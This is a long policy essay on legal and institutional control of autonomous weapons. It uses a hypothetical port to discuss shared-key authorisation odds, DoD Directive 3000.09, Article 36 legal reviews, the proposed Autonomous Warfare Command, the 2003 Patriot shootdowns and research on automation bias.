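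Eisenhower also loosened presidential control by authorising certain commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if they had no time to reach him, since a Soviet attack might have killed the president before any order went out. The first permission, in 1956, covered air defence, where the weapons would explode over or near American territory against incoming bombers. Broader instructions followed by 1959. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned in 1961 that a commander who could not reach the president might start a nuclear war on his own initiative, but Kennedy left the arrangement in place.

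A less risky way to save time was to send forces out before deciding whether to attack. Strategic Air Command could send its bombers towards the Soviet Union on a warning, and they would turn back unless they received a further, positive order to attack. Similarly, the port's charter already allows interceptors to launch on a forecast but not to fire on one.

All these devices restrain people below the president. The codes prove that an order is genuine, and two officers can check each other, but the president doesn't need anyone else to agree with the order. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to launch Minuteman missiles, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the training and later discharged him. A city that copied nuclear procedures would be well protected against a rogue drone operator but not against its own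 leader.

### The arithmetic of shared keys

Instead of one leader controlling force, several people can share control, and any large enough group of them can authorise its use. Forethought proposes this kind of multi-party authorisation for autonomous weapons, along with limits on how much force one person commands. The number of people who should have to agree can be worked out, at least roughly.

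At any given moment, each of five imagined key-holders has a 10 percent chance of being corrupt, meaning willing to approve an unlawful attack, and a 10 percent chance of being unreachable when a lawful order is needed. We assume for now that these chances are independent, so one holder's corruption makes another's neither more nor less likely. Under a three-of-five rule, abuse requires at least three corrupt holders. There are ten possible groups of three. The chance that all three members of a given group are corrupt and the other two holders are not is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.081 percent. Across all ten groups, the chance of exactly three corrupt holders is therefore 0.81 percent. Including the cases with four or five corrupt holders, the total is 0.86 percent.

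The rule fails when three or more holders are unreachable, because at most two are then left to approve. The calculation is the same, so this also happens 0.86 percent of the time.

| Who must approve | Chance of abuse | Chance that a lawful order fails |
|---|---|---|
| A single holder, with no others | 10% | 10% |
| Any one of five | 41% | 0.001% |
| Two of five | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| Three of five | 0.86% | 0.86% |
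| Four of five | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring three of five holders to agree cuts the risks of abuse and of being unable to act by a factor of about twelve, compared with a single holder. Requiring all five makes abuse almost impossible, but the port would be unable to act in two emergencies out of five. The "any one of five" row describes Eisenhower's arrangement if he had given each of five commanders permission to act alone. Someone would nearly always be available, but there would be a 41 percent chance that at least one commander was corrupt.

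The same calculation applies to stopping an attack. If any one of the five holders can veto, a single corrupt holder can leave the port defenceless, and the chance that at least one is corrupt is again 41 percent. Corrupt holders may also withhold approval to sabotage the defence. If they always do, each holder fails to approve a lawful order 19 percent of the time instead of 10, and the three-of-five rule fails in 5.1 percent of emergencies.

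The 10 percent figures are invented, and they would change a great deal if holders had to answer quickly. At three in the morning, perhaps 40 percent of holders would fail to answer within a minute, and a three-of-five rule would then fail 32 percent of the time. That failure rate might be tolerable for a decision that can wait ten minutes, but the rule would be too unreliable against drones 200 seconds from a fuel depot.

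### What makes key-holders fail together

The assumption most likely to be wrong is that the key-holders decide independently. Suppose that in one case out of twenty, the head of the administration has filled all five posts with loyalists, and that the earlier figures hold the rest of the time. The chance of abuse rises from 0.86 percent to about 5.8 percent, and most of it comes from the one case in twenty. Adding two more key-holders would hardly help if the same leader appointed them. Having different bodies choose the holders, for staggered terms, would help more.

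Shared information can be just as damaging, because five honest people who read the same false report may all approve a wrongful attack. In the port, an agent would probably summarise the camera feeds for the key-holders, so an error or deliberate deception in that summary would reach all five. At least some of them need another way to see what is happening, such as the raw video or a call to a lookout on the breakwater.

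Five copies of one AI model would make especially poor key-holders because they have the same training and will tend to make the same mistake when shown the same evidence. If the model wrongly approves an attack 10 percent of the time and all the copies err together, requiring three of them to approve still leaves the risk at 10 percent. Models from different suppliers would differ more, but they may share training data and weaknesses. An AI check can still be worth having if it can only refuse or raise an alarm, because it adds an obstacle without replacing a human.

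Holders can also become unreachable at the same time. The calculation fails if an attacker jams the harbour's mobile network or bombs the building where all five are meeting. The holders need separate communication links and should not all be in the same place. Fear can also affect several holders at once, since an official who watches soldiers arrest a colleague for refusing may approve the next order.

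### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

The United States is about to reorganise the control of its autonomous weapons, though officials have so far talked mostly about buying them faster. When Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, he argued that procurement could not keep up with the battlefield (Army Times, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, 2026). A two-page memo issued the same day gives the command its own personnel, budget and purchasing powers. It also has the command support the existing geographic commands, which run operations in regions such as the Pacific (Ryan, *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command*).

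Project Agincourt, the team preparing the command, followed with a one-page memo on 30 November. According to Vincent, the memo requires the team to consult Congress about the new powers by 31 December and name a candidate for commander by 7 January 2027, so that the command can begin work by 1 October 2027.

The president can create the command without Congress's approval and only has to notify Congress afterwards. Federal law (GovInfo, *Title 10—Armed Forces*) waives the notice requirement during hostilities or when they are imminent. President Obama used the same law to abolish a command in 2011. By default, orders go from the president to the defense secretary to the commander, but the president may direct otherwise.

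Congress would have to pass any legislation on budget and purchasing powers, and the Senate has to confirm the four-star commander, according to National Law Review. The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Insiders Call BS on Hegseth’s Big Project* reports that the administration put its request of about $54 billion for the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group into a separate budget bill that will be difficult to pass.

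The Senate Armed Services Committee has its own plan, a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command. The committee wants to permit the new command but not require it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*. The provision, section 917 of the Senate's defence bill for 2027, is more specific about who may give orders than what is known of the Pentagon's plan. Under the text published by Bill Sponsor, the new commander could not control forces in another command's region unless that region's commander handed over control or the defence secretary ordered it. The commander would have no responsibility for nuclear command systems or autonomous cyber weapons, and could not sign contracts above $20 million for experimental equipment.

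The limit on operational control is sensible, but the defense secretary can lift it alone. The secretary is already above both commanders in the chain of command, and section 917 does not require a second person to approve the transfer. The limit therefore protects a regional commander from an ambitious colleague better than it protects anyone from the secretary.

Some opponents object to this separation on military grounds. The Air & Space Forces Association's *Letter on Robotic and Autonomous Command NDAA Provision* (2026) argues that a special command would cut drones off from the commanders responsible for the fight and create gaps that an enemy could exploit. Mark Cancian of CSIS, quoted by The Daily Beast, also thinks it would be a very bad idea for the command to take over drone operations, and would prefer an agency that develops the weapons and passes them on to the services. These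 are good arguments about winning battles, but some distance between those who hold the weapons and those who order their use is valuable for preventing abuse. That distance was the idea behind the 1946 Act, but neither American plan provides much of it, because both halves of the system report to the same secretary.

Congress may not settle the matter soon. In early December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* described support for AUTOWARCOM in the annual defence bill as doubtful. Democrats are due to take control of both chambers in the next Congress and have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that retired general Jack Shanahan, the first head of the Pentagon's joint AI centre, told a conference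 in June that a human must remain the "final decider" and that Congress should not leave AI governance to Pentagon policy. A law requiring a human to make the final decision would be a start, but it should also specify how many humans must decide and who appoints them.

### A rule for the port

The port has to make two different kinds of decision. Shooting down an incoming drone is urgent and, if the drone carries nobody, a mistake destroys someone's machine. Firing from a patrol boat or striking the barge 30 kilometres out could kill people, but the port usually has several minutes to decide. A single approval rule would be either too slow for stopping drones or too loose for attacks that could kill people.

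For the interceptors, the port should follow Eisenhower's air-defence precedent with much tighter terms. The council authorises them in advance to stop uncrewed aircraft that attack over the port's territory and waters. Three officers serve on each watch, and any two can arm the system. With the same 10 percent risks, this rule is open to abuse 2.8 percent of the time and fails equally often. A failure at the start of a watch is rarely serious, because there is still time to wake another officer.

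Every other use of armed force needs three of five key-holders, all of them people:

- the head of the administration;
- the chair of the council;
- a councillor chosen by the opposition;
- the commander of the port's defence force;
- a residents' advocate, whom the city's judges appoint for a single term.

No judge holds a key, since the courts may have to rule on the attack afterwards. Civilians hold four of the five keys, so they can act without the commander, who cannot act alone. This arrangement is weak because the head of the administration, a friendly council chair and a commander who owes the post to either of them would together hold three keys. The charter should therefore require two-thirds of the council to approve the commander, which gives the opposition a say unless it is very small.

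If each of the five holders has a deputy who can use the key at any time, it is easier to reach someone for each key, and the chance that a lawful order fails drops to about 0.001 percent. But the chance of abuse rises from 0.86 to 5.1 percent, because two people can use each key. A better rule lets a deputy act only after the holder has failed to answer for two minutes, and requires an alert to the other four holders. The barge's drones need ten minutes to reach the port, so this leaves enough time for a decision.

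The clause could read:

*Two officers on watch may arm the interceptors against uncrewed aircraft attacking over the port's territory or waters. Any officer on watch may halt an engagement, and any two key-holders may disarm the system. All other armed force requires the approval of three key-holders, each of whom must have access to evidence that no AI agent has summarised. So does any change to the list of targets the interceptors can attack. No key-holder may approve by standing instruction or through an AI agent. These approvals do not replace a council mandate or an order from the national government where the charter requires one.*

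The sentence about the target list matters most, because without it two officers could use a software update to turn an air-defence system into a weapon against boats or people, and the five keys would not stop them. The port should enforce it with a coded lock in the drones, so that a new list will not load until three key-holders have entered their codes. The codes should be hard to guess.

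## Approving an autonomous system before it is used

The coded lock in the port's interceptors stops anyone from quietly changing their targets, but it doesn't show whether the software recognises those targets correctly. Someone has to test that before the drones go on duty, while they can still be refused. The best-documented procedure for this is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* notes that the first version, issued in November 2012, made the United States the first country with a formal policy on autonomy in weapons. The latest public text, the Department of Defense's *DOD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), keeps the same approach of banning no type of weapon but requiring senior officials' approval for some.

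### What the directive covers and leaves out

The directive applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons from design to use in the field, and to non-lethal as well as lethal force. It excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines, unexploded ordnance, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator guides manually, such as those guided by laser or wire.

Some of these exclusions make sense, since an unguided shell doesn't select a target. The exclusion of sea mines is stranger, because a mine explodes under whichever ship sets it off, with no operator involved, but separate treaties and policies cover mines. The gaps that matter for the port are cyber capabilities and unarmed systems. The directive would not require approval for an agent that crashed a hospital's computers in a counter-attack, or for the camera network that directs the interceptors.

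The directive also does not cover early science and technology work, Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 revision, told reporters, according to Breaking Defense. Human Rights Watch, which reviewed the new text with a Harvard law clinic, notes that the CIA is exempt too, although the agency has been actively involved in using armed drones.

### The human judgement standard

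The directive requires every weapon it covers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". A 2018 government white paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, calls it a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. The research service adds that human judgement means people deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than controlling it manually. A commander who confirms that only enemy radars are transmitting in an area, and then releases a radar-hunting drone there for two hours, has arguably met the standard, even though nobody sees the target before the drone hits it.

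Many people nevertheless believe that the directive requires a "human in the loop", meaning a person who authorises each attack. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who handled requirements in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said existing policy required this. Two months later General Mike Murray, the head of Army Futures Command, said much the same about attacks on people. Gregory Allen, writing for CSIS in 2022, showed that both were wrong and that the phrase appeared nowhere in Pentagon policy. The 2023 text does not contain it either. Yet in June 2026 a defence official told NOTUS, for its article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop".

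The official may have been describing current practice accurately. The Pentagon also said that month that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. But the armed forces can change their practice without amending the directive, and they are considering such a change. NDTV reports that the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says that future wars may require completely autonomous ones. If a charter is meant to require a person's approval for every shot, it has to say so explicitly.

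The mistake can also make a force too cautious. Pelini's office was developing defences against drones, and the directive allowed autonomy for that use and exempted it from senior review.

### Four uses that skip senior review

An autonomous weapon normally needs senior approval before development and again before it enters service. The directive exempts four uses:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, provided they have no mode in which they are meant to select their own targets.
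- Operator-supervised weapons that defend an installation, vehicle or ship with people in it against "time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning attacks that are very fast or very large. They may select only materiel, or equipment, as targets.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels on operations, again by attacking only materiel.
- Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as a jammer that cuts a drone's radio link.

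The exemptions for local defence fit weapons that navies have used for decades. Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks gave Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that shoots down missiles close to a ship, as one example in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

An exempt weapon still has to pass its tests and a legal review, and officials should record why it qualifies. Commanders may not use it for anything outside the exemption without senior approval. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from the senior review, although the Congressional Research Service describes the review as covering them. Whether a weapon needs the review therefore depends largely on who selects the target. Even a missile meant to kill people can be exempt if an operator selects each target.

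### What the approving officials check

Three officials must approve a weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest-ranking military officer. A second approval is required before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. A working group of lawyers, testers, AI specialists and military planners supports the officials.

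At the development stage, the officials verify that the design leaves room for human judgement, limits the risk to people and things that are not targets, and resists tampering and cyber-attack. If the weapon cannot complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or ask an operator before continuing. At the port, an interceptor might have to turn back if it has found no attacking drone after six minutes, or if the chase leads it over the old town. The officials also need a test plan, a preliminary legal review and a plan for following the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI.

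Before a weapon is fielded, someone must have demonstrated what was earlier only planned. Officials check that operators have been trained, can understand the controls and have a clear procedure for switching functions off. Tests must cover realistic conditions, including an enemy who adapts, and must show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. There must also be a system for detecting changes in the weapon's surroundings, data or use.

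This is a good list for a drafter to copy, but it contains no numbers. The directive requires tests to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works as intended, without stating how often it may attack the wrong target. Human Rights Watch notes that the 2012 version spoke of tests to "ensure" that weapons work as intended. Testing cannot guarantee that, so the newer phrase is more accurate, but a reviewer under pressure could call almost any result sufficient. The port should set a maximum error rate for each use before testing starts.

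Another weakness is that the officials all serve under the defence secretary, so they can stop an overeager programme manager much more easily than they can stop the secretary.

### When a changed weapon needs a new review

An approved weapon needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures become substantially different from those the officials approved. This rule is hard to apply to software. Developers improve a machine-learning system by retraining it on new data, and an interceptor not trained on the latest attack drone may need retraining within days. Allen warned in 2022 that a full review of every update could make an already difficult approval process impossible to complete. He suggested that the officials approve the method for producing training data and testing updates, and list in advance which new features would require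 another review. Car regulators work in a similar way.

The 2023 text exempts changes that are not substantial, but somebody has to decide which ones are. A military service or agency can ask the working group for advice on whether a weapon needs senior review, but a programme manager who thinks an update is minor may never ask.

The port could use Allen's method by keeping a fixed library of recorded harbour scenes, including some that developers never see. It could install an update the same day if the update performs at least as well on these scenes as the old version and does not change the targets or the patrol area. It would send any other update back to the reviewers.

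### The urgent-need waiver

Any of the four officials who take part in the reviews may ask the deputy defence secretary to waive them "in cases of urgent military need". The waiver can cover both approvals and the checks that go with them, but not the human judgement standard, the testing rules or the duty to conduct a legal review, which are set out in other parts of the directive. A weapon fielded under a waiver should therefore still be tested and lawful, but the senior officials no longer have to confirm that it is.

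The directive neither defines "urgent" nor sets an expiry date for waivers. Congress has since required the defence secretary to tell its defence committees about any waiver within 30 days, with the reasons, a description of the weapon and the expected duration, according to a summary by the Emerging Technology Observatory.

It is hard to say how well the reviews work. A Pentagon spokesperson said in March 2019 that the policy had not yet required a review of any weapon, and since the 2023 revision officials have declined to comment on individual weapons, according to DefenseScoop. Allen took the absence of applications up to 2022 as perhaps the strongest proof of how demanding the review was. He may be right, but there would also have been no applications if developers had kept their designs inside the exemptions, or if officers like Pelini had wrongly thought that autonomy was forbidden.

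### Legal review under Article 36

International law requires a separate review. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers look for a specific ban, such as the one on blinding lasers, and consider whether the weapon causes needless suffering and whether its users can direct it at a military target. They do not judge each later attack, so a rifle passes even though a soldier could use it to murder someone.

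Autonomy makes the legal review of a weapon harder because software makes some of the judgments that lawyers used to leave to the soldier. If an interceptor has to tell an attacker's boat from a fishing boat, the lawyers must assess that ability as part of the weapon, and they need test results to do it. Their conclusion holds only for conditions like those tested, because software that works on the open sea may fail in a crowded harbour.

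The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its own policy requires legal reviews, and Directive 3000.09 extends them to modifications as well as purchases. The United Kingdom has ratified it and is bound by Article 36. Military lawyers from its three services carry out the reviews at the Ministry of Defence's doctrine centre and repeat them as a project develops. The ministry's AI rules, known as JSP 936, require "appropriate human oversight", while its broader policy commits it to "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement", as The Cove, the Australian Army's professional journal, reports. Under that policy, weapons that find, select and attack targets without such involvement are unacceptable, whereas under the American directive three officials could approve them.

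The British limit is worded more firmly, though "context-appropriate" can be interpreted about as broadly as "appropriate". The American exemptions are more useful to a drafter because they specify the target, purpose and supervision, all of which an outsider can check.

Article 36 does not specify how long a review should take. In a September 2026 memo, Hegseth ordered lawyers to finish legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the information they need, according to *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* (ExecutiveGov). The memo also barred the services from repeating a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change created a new risk, and it required a signed explanation for every refusal. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reported a revised version in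 November.

Ten days may be plenty of time to decide on a familiar jammer, and requiring refusals to be signed is a good rule for any institution. But the deadline is risky for new recognition software unless "the information they need" includes thorough test results. The memo's instruction to weigh the danger of delay against the danger of using the weapon is fair, since a port without interceptors is also unsafe. A charter should also require signed reasons for approvals, because otherwise refusing will always be more work than approving.

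### NSPM-11 and the missing rewrite

The order to update the directive is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June. The memorandum sets out four pillars for AI in national security. Adoption means getting the most advanced models to users quickly and removing unnecessary barriers. Adaptation means using commercial and open-source AI from many suppliers. Assurance requires systems to be reliable, robust, steerable, controllable and rigorously tested, and it also limits what suppliers may do to a system in use. Accountability makes commanders and agency heads responsible for keeping the use of AI within the law, including the rules on free speech and surveillance.

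The updated directive must be consistent with these pillars, but the memorandum does not say what should happen to the exemptions, the three approvals or the human judgement standard. The pillars could support opposite answers, because an official could treat the senior review as a barrier to adoption or as part of assurance. Under the memorandum's definition of controllability, people must be able to monitor and correct a system, and an operator-supervised weapon can meet that requirement without anyone approving its shots.

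Horowitz, who left the Pentagon before the memorandum was issued, thought an update was already due and made sense given how fast the technology was changing. He found more continuity than change in the memorandum as a whole, but doubted that people would trust this White House to keep its promises of accountability (Nguyen and Horowitz, *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*).

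The 90-day deadline passed on 3 September. By early December no new version of the directive had become public, so nobody outside government can say what it would change. The milestones Vincent reported from the Pentagon's 30 November memo on the Autonomous Warfare Command don't include a new version. A finished text could exist without the public knowing, because the law requires the Pentagon to explain changes to the defence committees of Congress within 30 days but doesn't require it to tell the public.

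In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the Pentagon's existing review process into law (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Systems would need a way for operators to intervene, a fail-safe for manual control and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would also have to keep a register of failures and near misses. The House committee's version would mostly require the Pentagon to consider these issues when it updates the directive. Neither version would give the reviewers more staff, and the bill's testing rules would be handled by an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

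### Objections to the directive, and the Pentagon's replies

Human Rights Watch's main objection is that the directive rules nothing out. It wants a ban on weapons that operate without meaningful human control and on autonomous weapons that target people, with restrictions on the rest. The American government argued in a 2018 white paper that automated targeting can hit military objectives more accurately and with less harm to civilians. That may be true of some weapons, and a ban on all autonomy would give up those gains. The argument is weaker against a ban on weapons that target people, because their software has to judge whether a person is a fighter, a civilian or someone trying to surrender.

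States will not settle this by treaty soon. Talks in Geneva among more than 120 countries ended in November 2026 with an agreement to spend two more years on proposals, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). Nearly 100 of the countries had pushed for binding rules, but the talks required consensus, and the United States, Israel and Russia were among the opponents.

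Human Rights Watch also complains that nobody can tell what level of judgement is "appropriate" or who decides. According to Just Security, American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate because the right level depends on where and how a weapon operates. They are right that one rule cannot fit both a ship's missile defence and a drone over a city. But the reviewers could state the level for each weapon when they approve it, which would give a commander or a court a standard to apply.

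The 2023 text also dropped several references to "control". A Pentagon official told Human Rights Watch and other groups that the word had raised questions about how it differed from "judgement". Human Rights Watch prefers "control" because it covers the physical ability to stop a weapon as well as the decision to use it. This is the better argument for a charter, because an officer with excellent judgement still cannot stop a weapon if the stop button is broken.

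Another complaint is less convincing. The directive is meant to prevent "unintended engagements", and Human Rights Watch feared that the new definition of the term covered only attacks on the wrong target, leaving out unintended harm near the intended one. The official replied that the aim was to broaden the term. The full definition includes unacceptable collateral damage, so the directive still addresses at least the worst of that harm.

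The 2023 text also settles part of the dispute about what counts as a "specific target group" by excluding general classes or types of target, such as a particular model of tank. An operator therefore cannot select "all armed boats" and still call the weapon semi-autonomous. The definition does not address groups that scatter, so the port could let an approval lapse as soon as the software loses sight of any boat.

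The hardest objection concerns targeting software that is not itself a weapon. Under the directive, a program may find, identify and rank targets for a semi-autonomous weapon without review by a senior official, as long as an operator still selects the targets. Yet a fatal error may begin in that program. According to NOTUS, early in the Iran war American forces struck a school that their records labelled a military facility, reportedly because the data were out of date. NDTV reported that an estimated 120 children were killed. It is not established that AI chose the school, but even a perfect review of the missile would not have prevented this mistake.

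CSIS would close this gap by treating targeting software as a weapon and applying the directive to any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill. In reply, the Pentagon told NOTUS that the operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for the lawful use of AI. This is a sound rule for assigning blame, but following it does not reveal faults in the software before someone is killed.

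The number of programs is a better reason for hesitation. The Pentagon is building more than 300 projects with AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), which covers a report by Congress's Government Accountability Office. The office surveyed officials on ten of them. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use. The division that helps staff apply those principles had filled three of its ten posts. If the same three senior officials had to approve every program that might contribute to a death, they would probably end up reading only summaries before signing.

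The port can use a narrower rule. Software should go through the weapons review if it chooses a target, or if the officer choosing the target can see what is there only through that software. This rule covers the control-room agent that sends coordinates to an interceptor, but not the one that schedules the drones' battery changes.

### The port's interceptors on the flow chart

The directive includes a flow chart for deciding whether a weapon needs senior review. Suppose the port applies it to its 60 interceptors in operator-supervised mode. The port first uses them against 40 drones heading for the fuel depot. A commander then proposes using them the same way against six crewed boats approaching the breakwater.

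| Question | Incoming drones | Crewed boats |
|---|---|---|
| Has a senior review already covered this use, or is the weapon only semi-autonomous? | No | No |
| Is it a supervised weapon that hits only materiel, to defend a staffed place or crewed vehicle from a fast or massed attack? | Yes | No, if a boat with people aboard is not "materiel" |
| Is it a supervised weapon that hits only materiel, to defend uncrewed vehicles? | Not needed | No |
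| Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel? | Not needed | No, it rams |
| Result | No senior review | Senior review before development and before fielding |

The drones are the easy case, but the exemption from senior review applies only because people work at the depot, the attack leaves 200 seconds to respond, and an officer can halt the interceptors. The port would need a review if the depot ran without staff at night, if the officer went home, or if it wanted to send the interceptors out to sea to hunt for drones that were not attacking anything. Even with the exemption, testers should find out what the interceptors do when an air ambulance flies through the battle.

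The directive takes its definition of "materiel" from a Pentagon dictionary, which defines it broadly as the items that equip and support military activities. A lawyer could argue that an armed boat is materiel whoever is aboard, and that six of them racing towards a staffed depot are a time-critical attack. On that reading, the interceptors could ram crewed boats without senior review, so the port's charter should state that a vehicle with people in it counts as people rather than materiel.

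The port would still need the review if an officer picked each boat, because the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons excludes any weapon that also has an autonomous mode. A guided missile without that mode on one of the patrol boats would be exempt, although it would kill the same crew. The port should therefore review every guided weapon it means to use against people, whoever selects the target.

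Suppose the reviewers then test the interceptors on 300 groups of innocent boats, and the software leaves all of them alone. Software that wrongly attacked 1 percent of innocent groups would still have about a 5 percent chance of passing this test (0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times). At that rate, it would wrongly attack about 100 of the 10,000 groups that pass the port each year. To be equally confident that it would make no more than about one wrongful attack a year, the port would need roughly 30,000 trials without an error. The trials would also have to differ from one another, because a thousand recordings of the same foggy morning are closer to one trial than to a thousand. The reviewers should refuse the proposal until someone has done this work. Meanwhile, the officers can use the patrol boats, with three key-holders approving any shot.

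The port's reviewers should not all work for the head of the administration. An engineer chosen by the council, a lawyer appointed by the city's judges and the commander of the defence force would be harder to pressure all at once. Their approval should state the permitted targets and area, the required supervision and the maximum error rate, and it should apply to only one version of the software.

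The coded lock can enforce that last condition. When the reviewers approve a version, they sign its digital fingerprint, a short code that is computed from the whole program and changes if anyone alters a single line. Each interceptor checks the signature before it loads an update, and keeps running the old version if the signature is missing or wrong. Three of the five key-holders would still have to approve any change to the target list, but even all five could not load software that the reviewers had never tested.

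## Keeping human judgement effective while a system operates

Tests show how the port's interceptors behave in conditions the reviewers thought of. During operation, an officer in the control room may be the only one to notice that conditions are different from those tested. But a stop button only helps if the officer has time to press it and can tell when to. A charter that requires human judgement should therefore specify which decisions people make, and ensure they have the time and information to make them.

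### What a person can decide, and when

A commander sets the mission, such as protecting a fuel depot from drones, and then limits where and for how long the weapon may act. Once the weapon is deployed, an operator can approve its targets or call it off.

The early decisions are easier to make well because the council can spend weeks with lawyers and pilots deciding which parts of the harbour the interceptors may enter. But the council cannot know that an air ambulance will cross the harbour at ten past three next Tuesday. The operator may see the ambulance, but perhaps only seconds before an interceptor reaches it. Limits on area and time make up for some of this lack of time for judgement. If the interceptors may fly over only one stretch of water, and for only six minutes, the officers need to find out who else will be there then.

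Forms of human control over an operating weapon differ mainly in what happens when the operator does nothing. With a human "in the loop", the weapon holds its fire until someone approves the strike. With a human "on the loop", it attacks unless someone vetoes the strike. A weapon with only prior limits and no supervision attacks regardless of the operator's judgement, so those limits have to prevent every mistake. If an attacker jams the radio link, a weapon that needs approval can't fire, but a weapon supervised by veto can attack without anyone being able to stop it.

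### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot is an American missile system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) explains that operators make all the critical decisions in the Patriot's semi-automatic mode. In automatic mode, once an operator has set the system to "ready", it can fire by itself and the crew has only a few seconds to veto. American forces used automatic mode in the 2003 invasion of Iraq because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage each engagement.

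In March 2003 a Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado jet for an Iraqi radar-homing missile. The battery sent an electronic identification request and got no reply. The track met all the criteria for a hostile missile, and the battery shot the Tornado down. A Patriot battery later locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired on the battery and destroyed it. On 2 April, Patriots shot down an American F-18. The two shootdowns killed three crew members and made up 2 of the system's 11 engagements in the operation, or 18 percent, a share the US Army called unacceptable.

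According to the British accident report, the crew launched the missile that hit the Tornado, but they relied on a classification the software had already made. John Hawley, an army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for many years, found few points in the automated process where operators could influence what the system did.

Bode and Watts catalogued 28 air-defence systems and concluded that automation had moved operators from active control to passive supervision, leaving them with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". They also describe how an Iranian crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner in January 2020, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran said the operator had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data and tried to reach superiors for authorisation but could not get through. The crew may well have been firing manually, so requiring a person to press the button is not enough to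 keep human judgement effective.

The four systems that Bode and Watts studied in detail had all shot down the wrong aircraft, so these cases show how human control fails but not how often. Still, Bode and Watts's conditions for meaningful control are a good checklist. Operators need to understand how the system chooses targets and where it tends to go wrong. They also need to know what is happening around them and be able to question the machine's choice and abort the attack. In the port, officers should therefore know which objects the software confuses, see the civil airport's live traffic and have access to the raw video.

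### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

A human check can fail through automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. It can also fail through the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, which is rejecting a machine's advice even when there is good reason to trust it.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a task resembling air defence, in which they had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds, participants saw ten aircraft with partly or fully hidden features and had either ten or seven seconds to identify each one. In most rounds they then received advice, which was randomly right or wrong, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively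 tested or still in testing.

Participants changed their answer 23 percent of the time after receiving advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount and 16 percent for those with the most. People who had failed every practice round switched more than 25 percent of the time after AI advice, compared with 18 percent for those with perfect scores.

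Some switches were correct, because some of the advice was right. Among people who had done badly during practice, only about half the switches made by those who knew least about AI were correct, compared with nearly 70 percent for those who knew most. This suggests the port should teach its officers both how AI fails and how to recognise aircraft without it.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier study, using the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. Counting the trials in which the AI was right, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the public in 9.0 percent. When the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of following it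 was 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public.

The cadets had also been better at the practice task, but the gap remained after the researchers allowed for this. Military training may explain it, although the study cannot show which part of the training helped. Training did not seem to reduce the opposite error of rejecting correct advice, which both groups did in about 45 percent of trials. Some of those people may have trusted their own judgement, but in an air-defence crew each such rejection could let a drone through.

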